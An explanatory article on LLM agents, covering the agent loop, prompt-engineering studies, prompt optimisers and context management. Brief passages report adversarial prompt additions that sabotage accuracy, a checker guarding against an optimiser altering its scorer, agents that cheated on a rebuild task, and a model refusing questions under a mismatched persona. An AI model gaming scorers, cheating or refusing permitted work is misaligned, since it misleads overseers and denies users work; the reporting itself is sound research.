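# From Prompts to Context Engineering and Verifier-Checked Agent Loops

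## How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in response. People first steered these models with prompts, which are instructions that a person or a program gives a model for one response or one task. Developers have since gained broader control by choosing everything else the model sees, building the software in which it acts, and setting up systems that start the work, check it and start it again while nobody is typing. "Control" here means steering work towards what a person wants. AI safety researchers often use the word for the separate problem of containing a model that might act against its operators.

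Most of the evidence on these methods comes from software development. Programmers adopted them early, and a computer can run code and compare the result with the intended one, which is not possible for most other work.

### Tokens, the context window and the missing memory

Models read and write text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the sentence "tiktoken is great!" is split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Other tokenizers may split the same sentence differently, so the count depends on the model as well as the text.

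Providers charge for input tokens (the text sent to the model) and output tokens (the text it returns), often at different rates. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before the visible answer, and providers bill these as output. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a model answers a multiple-choice question with the single letter C and uses 32 output tokens.

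The context window, also measured in tokens, is all the text a model can take into account in one call, meaning one request and its response. It has a fixed maximum length. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the system prompt (standing instructions), every earlier message, any documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the response itself, including reasoning. Anthropic's current models have a limit of one million tokens, and some older ones have a limit of 200,000. The smaller limit is about 500 pages of text, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, so the larger one is roughly 2,500 pages, which is still far less than a large software project contains.

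A model keeps what it learned in training, but it retains nothing of a conversation between calls. When a chatbot appears to remember an earlier message, the software has sent that message again. If a program asks for a joke and then asks why it is funny, the second request has to include the first question and the joke along with the new question. Anthropic's interface even accepts earlier "replies" that a developer wrote instead of the model.

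Providers offer to store the history on their servers, so that a developer sends only the new messages. But the model still has to process the old text. OpenAI, for instance, bills all the earlier tokens as input with each request.

### One agent run, step by step

A model by itself can only return text. It becomes an agent when the software around it offers tools, which are operations such as reading a file or running a command, and feeds the results back. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter. The one he settled on is short: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", wrote Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. (LLM stands for large language model.)

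*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets a model use tools. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it a list of tools along with the prompt. One tool, "shell", has a one-line description (it runs a command and returns the output) and blanks for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. To use the tool, the model generates a short piece of structured text that names "shell" and fills in the blanks. The harness, not the model, reads this request and runs the command. It then appends the output to the text so far and calls the model again.

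Fixing a failing test makes a good small example. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of a project's code and compare the results with the ones its programmers expect. A test fails when the two differ. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a run that begins when a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the name of a code file:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, the system prompt and the list of tools. The model responds with a request to run the test suite. The harness runs it, and the output shows three failures.
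2. The harness calls the model again, with everything from the first call plus the test output. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests, and the harness supplies both.
3. The context now holds the instruction, the failures and the two files. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then a second run of the tests. All three pass.
4. On the last call the model generates only text, a sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass. The response contains no tool request, so the harness ends the run and shows the sentence to the developer.

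This cycle of calling the model, running the tool and returning the result is called the agent loop. Anthropic calls each pass through the loop a turn, so the example has four turns, while Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the developer's message and the final answer.

Nobody fixed the order of these steps beforehand. If the first test output had pointed to a different file, the model could have requested that file. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) uses Anthropic's distinction between a workflow, where the developer sets the sequence in advance, and an agent, where the model chooses the next step.

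The harness resends the history on every pass, so the text keeps growing. If each pass adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call contains about 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together contain about five million. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent grows with the square of the number of passes. Providers store and reuse the computation for the unchanged opening part of the text, so the model's processing grows roughly linearly. A run with hundreds of tool calls can still exhaust the context window, and the harness then has to replace the history with something shorter.

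The run in the example ended because a response contained no tool request. The tests did pass, but the harness would also have ended the run if the model had skipped the second test run and generated the same closing sentence. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for developers, gives the stop criterion for such a run as "Claude judges it has completed the task or needs additional context". Developers can add cruder limits on the number of passes or on spending, which cap the cost of a run but don't check the quality of the result. Anthropic's toolkit sets neither limit by default. A limit of two passes would have stopped the example before the edit.

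### Where the loop comes from

Engineers built machines around similar cycles long before language models. Macedo mentions the sense-plan-act cycle from robotics and a cycle from autonomic computing in which a system monitors itself, analyses what it finds, makes a plan and executes it.

The usual reference for language-model agents is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier systems had let models browse the web or pick a robot's next move. *ReAct* added "thoughts", passages of reasoning that the model generates between actions. A thought adds text to the context, where it can influence the next action, but it doesn't change the outside world or return a result. The model cycled through thought, action and observation. To answer questions, it could search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. The "finish" action ended the loop, as a final message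 without a tool request does today.

The experiments used Google's PaLM-540B with a few worked examples in the prompt and, in the main comparisons, no extra training. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the model completed 71% of 134 unseen games with its best prompt, against 45% with the best prompt that left out the thoughts. The average over six ReAct prompts was 57%, which is a fairer guide to performance when the best prompt isn't known in advance. ReAct did less well on questions that required several Wikipedia passages. It answered 27.4% correctly, slightly below the 29.4% that the same model reached by reasoning step by step without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including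 cases where the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

Later work disputes the explanation for the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the test task, and reports that even substituting synonyms in the examples affected the results. This weakens the case for interleaved thoughts as a prompting technique much more than the case for the loop, which coding agents have kept, because the version without thoughts also acted, read the result and acted again.

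It is harder to say how much the loop adds. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison that the AI researcher Andrew Ng reported in March 2024. GPT-3.5 in an agent loop reached up to 95.1% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while the stronger GPT-4 reached 67.0% without worked examples or a loop. The 95.1% is a best case, and short, self-contained problems suit the method. Still, the gap is large given that the loop did not change the weaker model itself.

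### Repositories, pull requests and benchmarks

A developer who repairs a file on their own machine still has to get the change into the product. Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store of a project's files and the record of every change to them. A programmer usually works on a separate line of development, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the project. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting repositories, reviewers of a pull request can see the changed lines, the discussion and the results of automated checks, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. Someone responsible for the project then merges the change, asks for more work or rejects it.

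The automated checks come from continuous integration, a practice in which programmers frequently commit code to a shared repository and a server builds the project and tests what they commit. The checks can also cover formatting and security. The server can run them when new code arrives or on a schedule, and GitHub's *Continuous integration* explains that the results appear in the pull request. An agent's change can go through the same test run and merge decision as a person's. Both happen outside the agent, and the project's maintainers may not want a change even if it passes every test.

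Researchers have turned this arrangement into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that models can be compared. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem is based on a real issue (a report of a fault or a request for a change) and the pull request that went with it. The model receives the issue description and the repository, and edits the code. The scoring software then runs the tests that belong to the issue and counts the problem as solved if the edited repository passes. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, but that figure is now out of date.

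The tests themselves also needed checking. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists the faults that led OpenAI and the SWE-bench team to issue a revised version, SWE-bench Verified: vague descriptions, environments that were hard to set up, and tests so specific that they went beyond the issue. An over-specific test can reject a sound repair, so a score based on passed tests only approximates the number of problems solved.

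### Four layers of control

Lulla and colleagues arrange the ways of guiding a coding agent in four layers, according to the unit that each one controls.

| Layer | Unit it controls | What a developer writes or sets up |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | One instruction | The wording of a request, reusable templates |
| Context engineering | One model call | Project notes and rules that go to the model with the request |
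| Harness engineering | One agent run | Tools, connections to other software, helper agents |
| Loop engineering | Repeated agent runs | Schedules, stop conditions, budgets, separate checking agents |

Each layer contains the one before. Repeated runs consist of single runs, each run consists of model calls, and every call includes an instruction. This is why Macedo rejects the slogan that loops have made prompting obsolete. A loop is a prompt repeated with scaffolding around it. The boundaries between layers are also blurry. For example, a file of project rules counts as context, but it reaches the model only because the harness loads it.

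In the test-fixing example, the developer's sentence belongs to the first layer. The test output and the two files in the context window belong to the second, and the tools that fetched them belong to the third. The fourth layer, an outer loop, was missing, because a person noticed the failing tests and started the run. With an outer loop, a failed build in continuous integration could start the run, and a check on the result would determine whether to start another.

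The term "context engineering" came into use in 2025, "harness engineering" in early 2026 and "loop engineering" in June 2026, but the practices are older. Developers were restarting agents from simple scripts by July 2025, almost a year before anyone called this loop engineering, and some of them dispute that the name describes anything new.

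## Steering a model with a single prompt

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) describes prompt engineering as writing input text that directs a model and improves its results without changing its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Wording matters because a model generates its response one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Changing a word in the prompt changes the odds of every token that follows. Early differences in the response carry forward because the model's output becomes part of the text it continues.

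Sometimes rewording a prompt changes how much work the model does. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave 29 models maths problems and varied only the sentence that asks for the final answer. Some wordings led the models to write out their working more often, and accuracy rose with it. When the researchers cut the answers off after a few words, leaving no room for working, accuracy did not change with the wording.

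Irrelevant text can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. The resulting prompt contained remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The result is a worst case, because nobody would write that prompt by accident.

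### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Few-shot prompting was one of two techniques that dominated the early years. The prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) made the method famous. In that paper, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without examples and 71.2% with them.

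Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before the answer. Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), using prompts with examples that included the reasoning as well as the answer. The accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. A simpler version soon replaced the examples with an instruction to think step by step.

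Developers have since trained models to reason without being asked, which has removed most of the benefit of asking. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. In models running without built-in reasoning, five prompts that asked for reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points, and the differences among the five were too small to matter. In four open-weight models that already reasoned, none of the five changed accuracy by more than about half a point. With the same plain prompt, turning on built-in reasoning added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

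Telling a model to "think step by step" also slows its responses. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025) reports that the instruction raised the average accuracy of two OpenAI reasoning models by about 3% and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.3%, while responses took 20–80% longer. Older models without built-in reasoning gained more on average but could become less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, answered far fewer questions correctly in all 25 trials with the instruction.

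Written reasoning still raises accuracy, but the measured gains can be small because models may reason without being asked. Ariel and colleagues point out that most studies compare chain-of-thought with "direct" answers but let the model reason before giving them. By that comparison, the most accurate model in their study, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, gained only 2.7 points from chain-of-thought on competition maths. It had given long answers to 79% of the questions even though the prompt asked for no working. The gain was 16.0 points over answers that the researchers cut short.

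Examples can now lower accuracy for a related reason. When Ariel and colleagues placed five questions with bare answers before GSM8K problems, average accuracy fell by 5.7 points because the models copied the short format and nearly stopped writing out their working. But the effect varies by model family. In Rudyk and colleagues' tests on 218 Python programming tasks, structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, or even made its results worse, while Qwen2.5, a smaller model from Alibaba, still benefited substantially from examples.

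### How far a rewording moves the score

A benchmark normally asks each question in one wording. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that choice matters. One model reworded each problem, a second discarded rewordings that changed the correct answer, and a third graded the responses. The study tested eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings kept per problem.

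Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording. If a problem counts as solved only when the model gets every version right, the score falls to 38.2%. If one correct version is enough, it rises to 99.2%. The last two scores combine the worst or best result for each problem separately, and no single style of wording would produce either one. Across all the models and benchmarks, 67.2% of problems had at least one rewording that changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. A single random rewording changed the result on 30% of those, or about a fifth of all problems. Since the changes go both ways, a model's total score moves by less than that.

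Some changes did much more damage than others. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of the previously correct answers wrong, while adding blank space made 11.7% of them wrong. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more correct answers from rewording than they gain, partly because a model that starts with 93% of its answers correct has few wrong ones left to fix.

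No one checked that the rewordings kept their meaning. If some of them lost a fact that the problem needed, the measurements overstate the damage from rewording. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result from a separate test, in which paraphrases of one question drew at least two different answers in 15–30% of cases. A difference between two prompts on a handful of questions may therefore be due to chance.

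### Personas, politeness and threats

Popular advice recommends opening a prompt with a role, such as "You are a world-class physics expert". The Wharton group tested this on six models from 2024 and 2025 in *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) and found no expert persona that reliably improved accuracy on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did improve on a second benchmark, but its successor did not. When given a mismatched role, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 10 of 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. A persona may still help set tone or format, which these tests did not measure.

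Studies of politeness in prompts contradict one another and do not support a general rule. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, but they used only 50 base questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) used 570 questions with ten runs per tone and found almost no difference, with 89.0% accuracy for rude prompts and 88.7% for polite ones. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts tended to do worse, scoring lower in 27 of 36 comparisons, although Gemini showed no significant effect. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) tested three languages and found that the effect depends on both the language and the model.

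Small average effects can hide large changes on individual questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), replacing "Please" with "I order" moved GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by up to 60 points in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the full set. The group's *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (2025) tested threats and offers of money. It found no meaningful overall effect, but swings of up to 36 points on individual questions, and no way to predict which questions would benefit. These tricks probably stay popular because someone who tries one on a single question can see a dramatic improvement that doesn't carry over to the next.

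### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation replaces such anecdotes with measurement. Churchill (2026), in *We Rebuilt a Research Paper's Self-Tuning Loop in 110 Lines*, reduces it to five steps:

1. Run the current prompt on a set of examples and score the results.
2. Look at the failures and name their main cause.
3. Rewrite the prompt to address that cause.
4. Score the new prompt, and keep it only if it beats the old one.
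5. Repeat until the score reaches a target or the budget runs out.

Churchill's demonstration used six yes-or-no questions and a scorer that accepted only the exact word. The first prompt, which called for a brief explanation, scored 0 because the model answered every question in a full sentence. The program identified the cause and produced a prompt that allowed only "yes" or "no", which scored 100. The model could evidently already answer the questions, so the rewrite fixed only the format. Churchill warns that with a weak scorer the same loop will quickly optimise towards the wrong thing.

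Agrawal and colleagues built GEPA, an optimiser for systems that may contain several prompts. It runs a candidate set of prompts on a small batch of examples and collects the scores along with any explanatory text, such as error messages. A language model uses this record to rewrite one of the prompts. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger set. The next round may start from any candidate in the pool that is best on at least one example, even if its average is lower, since it may contain a lesson that the overall leader lacks. On four tasks, this rule produced roughly twice the gain of always revising the top scorer.

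GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score over six tasks from 53.0% to 65.2%. It raised the smaller Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2% to 54.9%, while training that model's parameters with a method called GRPO raised it to 48.9%. GRPO did better on competition maths, but it used 24,000 trial runs per task, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA.

The optimised prompts differ greatly from the popular tricks. For HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, one prompt began as a one-line request for a search query. The final version explained that the first search usually covers only part of the question and the next query should target what is missing. It gave an example: if the first result describes a small parish and the question is about the wider region, search for the region. This prompt supplies knowledge about the task, which a phrase such as "you are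 an expert" doesn't.

*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), developed at Cisco, hands the process to a coding agent, Claude Code, which can inspect every intermediate step of a system, trace failures to the step that caused them and propose a change. A separate agent checks that the proposal doesn't leak answers into the prompt or alter the scorer. The optimising agent can read individual training cases but sees only total scores on the validation and test sets, which makes it harder to tailor the prompt to particular questions.

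In the HotpotQA trials with GPT-4.1 Mini, the starting prompts scored 39.2% on the validation set. FAPO sorted the training failures into 13 responses that were nearly right but too wordy, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. A rule to keep answers short raised the validation score to 65.7%, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. FAPO then attributed the remaining failures to the search step and judged that rewriting the prompts further was unlikely to help. Much of the improvement came from matching a scorer that accepts only the exact answer, not from a gain in knowledge, though exact answers are valuable if other software has to read the output.

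FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 14.1 points. That average overstates what better prompts can do, because in six of the comparisons FAPO also changed the system around the prompts. In the other 12, where it changed only the prompts, FAPO won nine and led by an average of about 4.3 points. Gains can also shrink on new examples. When FAPO tuned GPT-5's prompt for classifying security flaws, accuracy rose by 7.0 points on the development cases and 4.0 on the test cases. Most of the evidence for both optimisers comes from small models, so it is less clear how much the strongest models would gain.

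### What one prompt cannot do

The six comparisons in which FAPO changed the system show the limits of rewriting prompts. Three of them used HoVer, a benchmark that requires evidence from several Wikipedia articles to judge a claim. The system was retrieving too few of these articles, and no instruction could have made up for the missing ones. FAPO identified the problem and added more searches. GPT-5.4 Mini then scored 80.3%, compared with 31.8% with GEPA's optimised prompts.

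The same limit applies to everyday work. A model asked to repair auth.ts, the file from the earlier example, has to guess unless the prompt also contains the code. Developers can paste such information into the prompt, or keep whatever rarely changes in project instruction files that the harness loads each time.

Even with all the facts, the model depends on the harness to save the corrected file, run the tests and report a failure. An instruction to "check your work" produces more text from the same model, which may repeat the same mistake. The prompt also can't restart the work at a later time once the response is complete.

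### Is prompting over?

Outer loops address several of these limits. In June 2026, statements by the programmers Boris Cherny and Peter Steinberger helped spread the slogan that developers should stop prompting their agents and design loops instead. The slogan has some merit as advice about where to spend effort, since a person who types "now run the tests" after every edit is doing a job that software can do. Macedo notes that practitioners regard the check that decides when work is done, more than the instruction, as the hard part of a loop.

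The slogan is wrong if it means that wording no longer matters. Macedo's reply, that a loop is itself a repeated prompt with scaffolding, fits the optimisation results well. FAPO is a loop that runs a system, scores it and tries again, and on HotpotQA it produced a better prompt. FAPO also depends on instructions its developers wrote for Claude Code and on a written playbook for each task. Automation took over part of the writing, but the output still depended on the wording. A poor instruction may even do more harm in an unattended loop, because the loop can send it hundreds of times with nobody there to notice an odd response and rephrase the request.

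Many jobs also don't need a loop. By Macedo's criterion, a loop is worth building only if the result of one run changes what the next one does. A weekly summary that doesn't use the previous week's result needs only a scheduled prompt.

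## Context engineering, or choosing what the model sees

Context engineering means deciding what goes into the context window at each model call, and what to leave out, shorten or store elsewhere. The prompt is only one part of what the window holds. In the run that repaired auth.ts, the window soon held a test log and two code files besides the developer's one-sentence request. If the run had gone on for another forty calls, the log would have been out of date but still taking up space, and rewording the request would not have removed it.

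Context engineering is also broader than retrieval, in which software searches documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval only adds text, but an agent's history grows with every command it runs, so the harness also needs rules for what to keep in the prompt.

### Where the term comes from

The term "context engineering" was spreading by 27 June 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify. Lütke preferred it to "prompt engineering" because he saw the core skill as supplying everything that makes a task "plausibly solvable" for the model. Andrej Karpathy, a former Tesla and OpenAI researcher, had endorsed the term two days earlier, as Breunig (2025) recorded in *Prompts vs. Context*. Karpathy described the work as "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step", including worked examples,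 retrieved documents, tools and history. The Decoder's *Shopify CEO and ex-OpenAI researcher agree that context engineering beats prompt engineering* also reports his warning that too little context leaves the model without what it needs, while too much may raise costs and lower performance.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* turned the slogan into a working method. It presents context engineering as the successor to prompt engineering, in which a prompt is written once, whereas context is selected again at every call. The stated goal is to find the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely.

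### Why more text can hurt

The preference for small contexts goes back to tests of earlier models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites the two best-known results. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long input. In 2025, the company Chroma reported that performance falls as the input grows, even when it contains the relevant information, and called this "context rot".

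Anthropic offers two explanations. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, every token can draw on every other, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many pairs of tokens. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones. Length may not be the main cause, however. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes the loss in retrieval tasks to competing text. If that is right, an outdated copy of a file could do more harm than the same amount of unrelated text. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) mentions recent work that links the failures to how much reasoning a question requires.

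The problem persisted in many models in 2026. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. Median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Much of the drop came from invented answers about things the documents never mention. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of such answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

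Stronger models working as agents seem much less sensitive to context length. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks, first with the full history and then with a harness that kept the context below limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points. The shorter histories produced no consistent gain, which suggests that the long ones did no serious damage. But the typical full history on one of the main benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, was only 18,000 to 32,000 tokens long, so this test can't show what happens in much longer runs. Salle and colleagues tested longer runs and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness cut the history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. For such models, cost and the fixed size of the window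 are now stronger reasons than accuracy to keep the context short.

### What resending the history costs

Suppose each step of a run adds 2,000 tokens, and the harness sends the whole history every time. The first call contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the fortieth 80,000. Over 40 steps the model reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,640,000 input tokens.

Now suppose the harness never sends more than the latest 20,000 tokens. The first ten calls are unchanged and add up to 110,000 tokens. The other thirty contain 20,000 each, or 600,000 together. The total is 710,000, which is 57% fewer than without the limit.

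Caching can make the rolling limit more expensive than keeping the full history, because providers usually charge less when a call opens with text they have already processed. With the full history, each call repeats the previous one and adds 2,000 tokens at the end, so nearly all of it comes from the cache. The rolling limit drops the oldest text at every step, which changes the opening, so the model has to process the remaining text again.

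| | Total input tokens | Processed afresh | Reused from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1,640,000 | 80,000 | 1,560,000 |
| Latest 20,000 tokens only | 710,000 | 620,000 | 90,000 |

If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the full history costs as much as 236,000 ordinary tokens and the shorter one 629,000. The limit saves money only if the cached price is above about 37% of the normal one. A high share of cached text is realistic. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports coding runs in which about 93% of input tokens came from the cache. A harness can get most of the savings from both caching and a shorter history by cutting rarely and in large pieces, because the text then stays the same between cuts.

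Cached text still costs the provider money, because the model uses all of it to generate each new token. Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models with the history already cached and found that generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Customers rarely notice, because providers usually quote one price per token regardless of context length.

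### Loading files on demand

The simplest way to keep text out of the window is not to load it until the model needs it. The harness gives the model file names, links or saved queries, and the model requests the contents with its tools. It can search a folder for a word or read only the first lines of a large file. Anthropic notes that file names and folders are informative, since a file called test_utils.py in a folder of tests probably has a different purpose from one in the main code. Its coding agent, Claude Code, loads a project's instruction file at the start and finds everything else by searching. Searching during the run is slower than having the text ready, and a model that searches badly fills its window with useless results.

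Belcak and colleagues compared this method with loading the full text into the model's window, using seven benchmarks with long inputs. They saved the documents as files and let the model read them with ordinary command-line tools. Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher with the files than with the full text, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher. The amount of text the models read stayed roughly constant as the documents got longer.

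The largest gains probably overstate the benefit of a short context. Some test documents were longer than Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, and several benchmarks involve finding hidden facts or numbers, which a search command can locate exactly. Developers can still use this advantage, but it comes from the tools as much as from the shorter context.

### Shortening old tool results

Once a model has read a test log and acted on it, it rarely needs the full log again. The harness can replace the log with a short marker and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged, without an extra model call. Anthropic calls this one of the safest ways to free space.

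In August 2026, Lewis (2026) tested a version of it in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changing the settings of one harness rather than replacing the harness. When the text reached half the window, the harness began to shorten old tool results, keeping the beginning and end of each. It kept the four newest results complete and gave older ones less and less room. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The harness also stepped in when the agent repeated a failing command or kept rereading files without editing, and it prevented a few common command errors. The comparison version sent the full conversation each time and stopped when the window was full.

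Both versions used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 480 seconds per attempt. The table shows the number of tasks solved completely.

| Context window (tokens) | Full history | Shortened results and stall handling |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The changes recovered about half of the solutions lost for lack of space with the smallest window, but made no difference with the largest. Lewis also found gains at the smallest window for three other open-weight models, and the biggest gain was from 22 to 53 solutions.

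The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a harness that stops when the window is full is a weak baseline. The improved version also kept working after the other had stopped, and used about twice as many input tokens (80.7 million against 37.8 million). Lewis didn't test the parts separately, so the gain can't be attributed to shortening alone.

A larger study by Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, points to the same mechanism. It compared five strategies at four window sizes with four open-weight models. On SWE-bench Verified, managing the context raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 with a 128,000-token window. Over the same range, the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 78.7% to 8.7%. The benefit came mostly from letting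 runs continue to the end. The choice of strategy had little effect on success, but it did affect cost. The cheapest strategy on average was to shorten tool results first, when the history reached 60% of the usable window, and to summarise only if the history still grew past 85%.

### Summarising the history

Developers call the summarising step compaction. The harness asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and starts a fresh window with the summary. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the harness adds the five files the agent used most recently. Most harnesses wait until the window is 90–95% full. The agent can't work during compaction, which *Slipstream* (2026) found took up 26–44% of the total time per request on average.

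A summary has to include what the rest of the run will need, and *KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary can guarantee this. Because a summary is shorter than its source, two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose one user wrote "don't touch the billing folder" and another didn't. If both summaries leave the remark out, the model can't distinguish the two sessions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a subtler risk, which is that rewording the work in a summary can make a tentative idea look settled.

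Repeated summaries compound the loss because each one draws on the one before, so a rule that drops out doesn't come back. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original. The rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness's instructions explicitly required summaries to include constraints to keep.

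GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51. The GPT models summarised very often, so part of the rise may reflect which models reached a thirtieth summary. The study also doesn't show that forgetting a rule led agents to break it, since the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

Summaries omit some kinds of instructions more often than others. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a forgotten feature from the code it has already written, but that code doesn't show what the agent was told to leave alone.

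This also explains why the problem barely shows up in benchmark scores. Belcak and colleagues summarised the history after every action. Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified this way, against 70.0% with the full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 84.4% to 82.4%. But their harness restored the original task word for word in every new context window, and the score depended only on whether the code worked. Keeping the first message intact is a simple protection that can be added to any harness. It doesn't cover instructions that the user adds halfway through, which need to be stored separately.

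### Notes, helper agents and playbooks

One such place is a file, where the agent records its progress, decisions and open questions during the run, then rereads them after its window is cleared. Anthropic describes a Claude model playing Pokémon that kept maps, battle strategies and running counts over thousands of steps, and resumed from its notes after each reset. There was no comparison run without notes, so the example shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how much it adds. Outer loops go further and restart the agent with an empty window on every iteration.

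Saving the complete history to disk has not helped in tests. Fan and colleagues gave models a tool for recalling tool results that the harness had removed. In more than half of the settings, no model ever used it, and it did not improve success. Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation before each summary and also found no benefit. An archive is useful only if something prompts the model to search it, and a model that has lost a detail may also have lost the information that would lead it to search. Short notes that the harness loads automatically avoid this problem.

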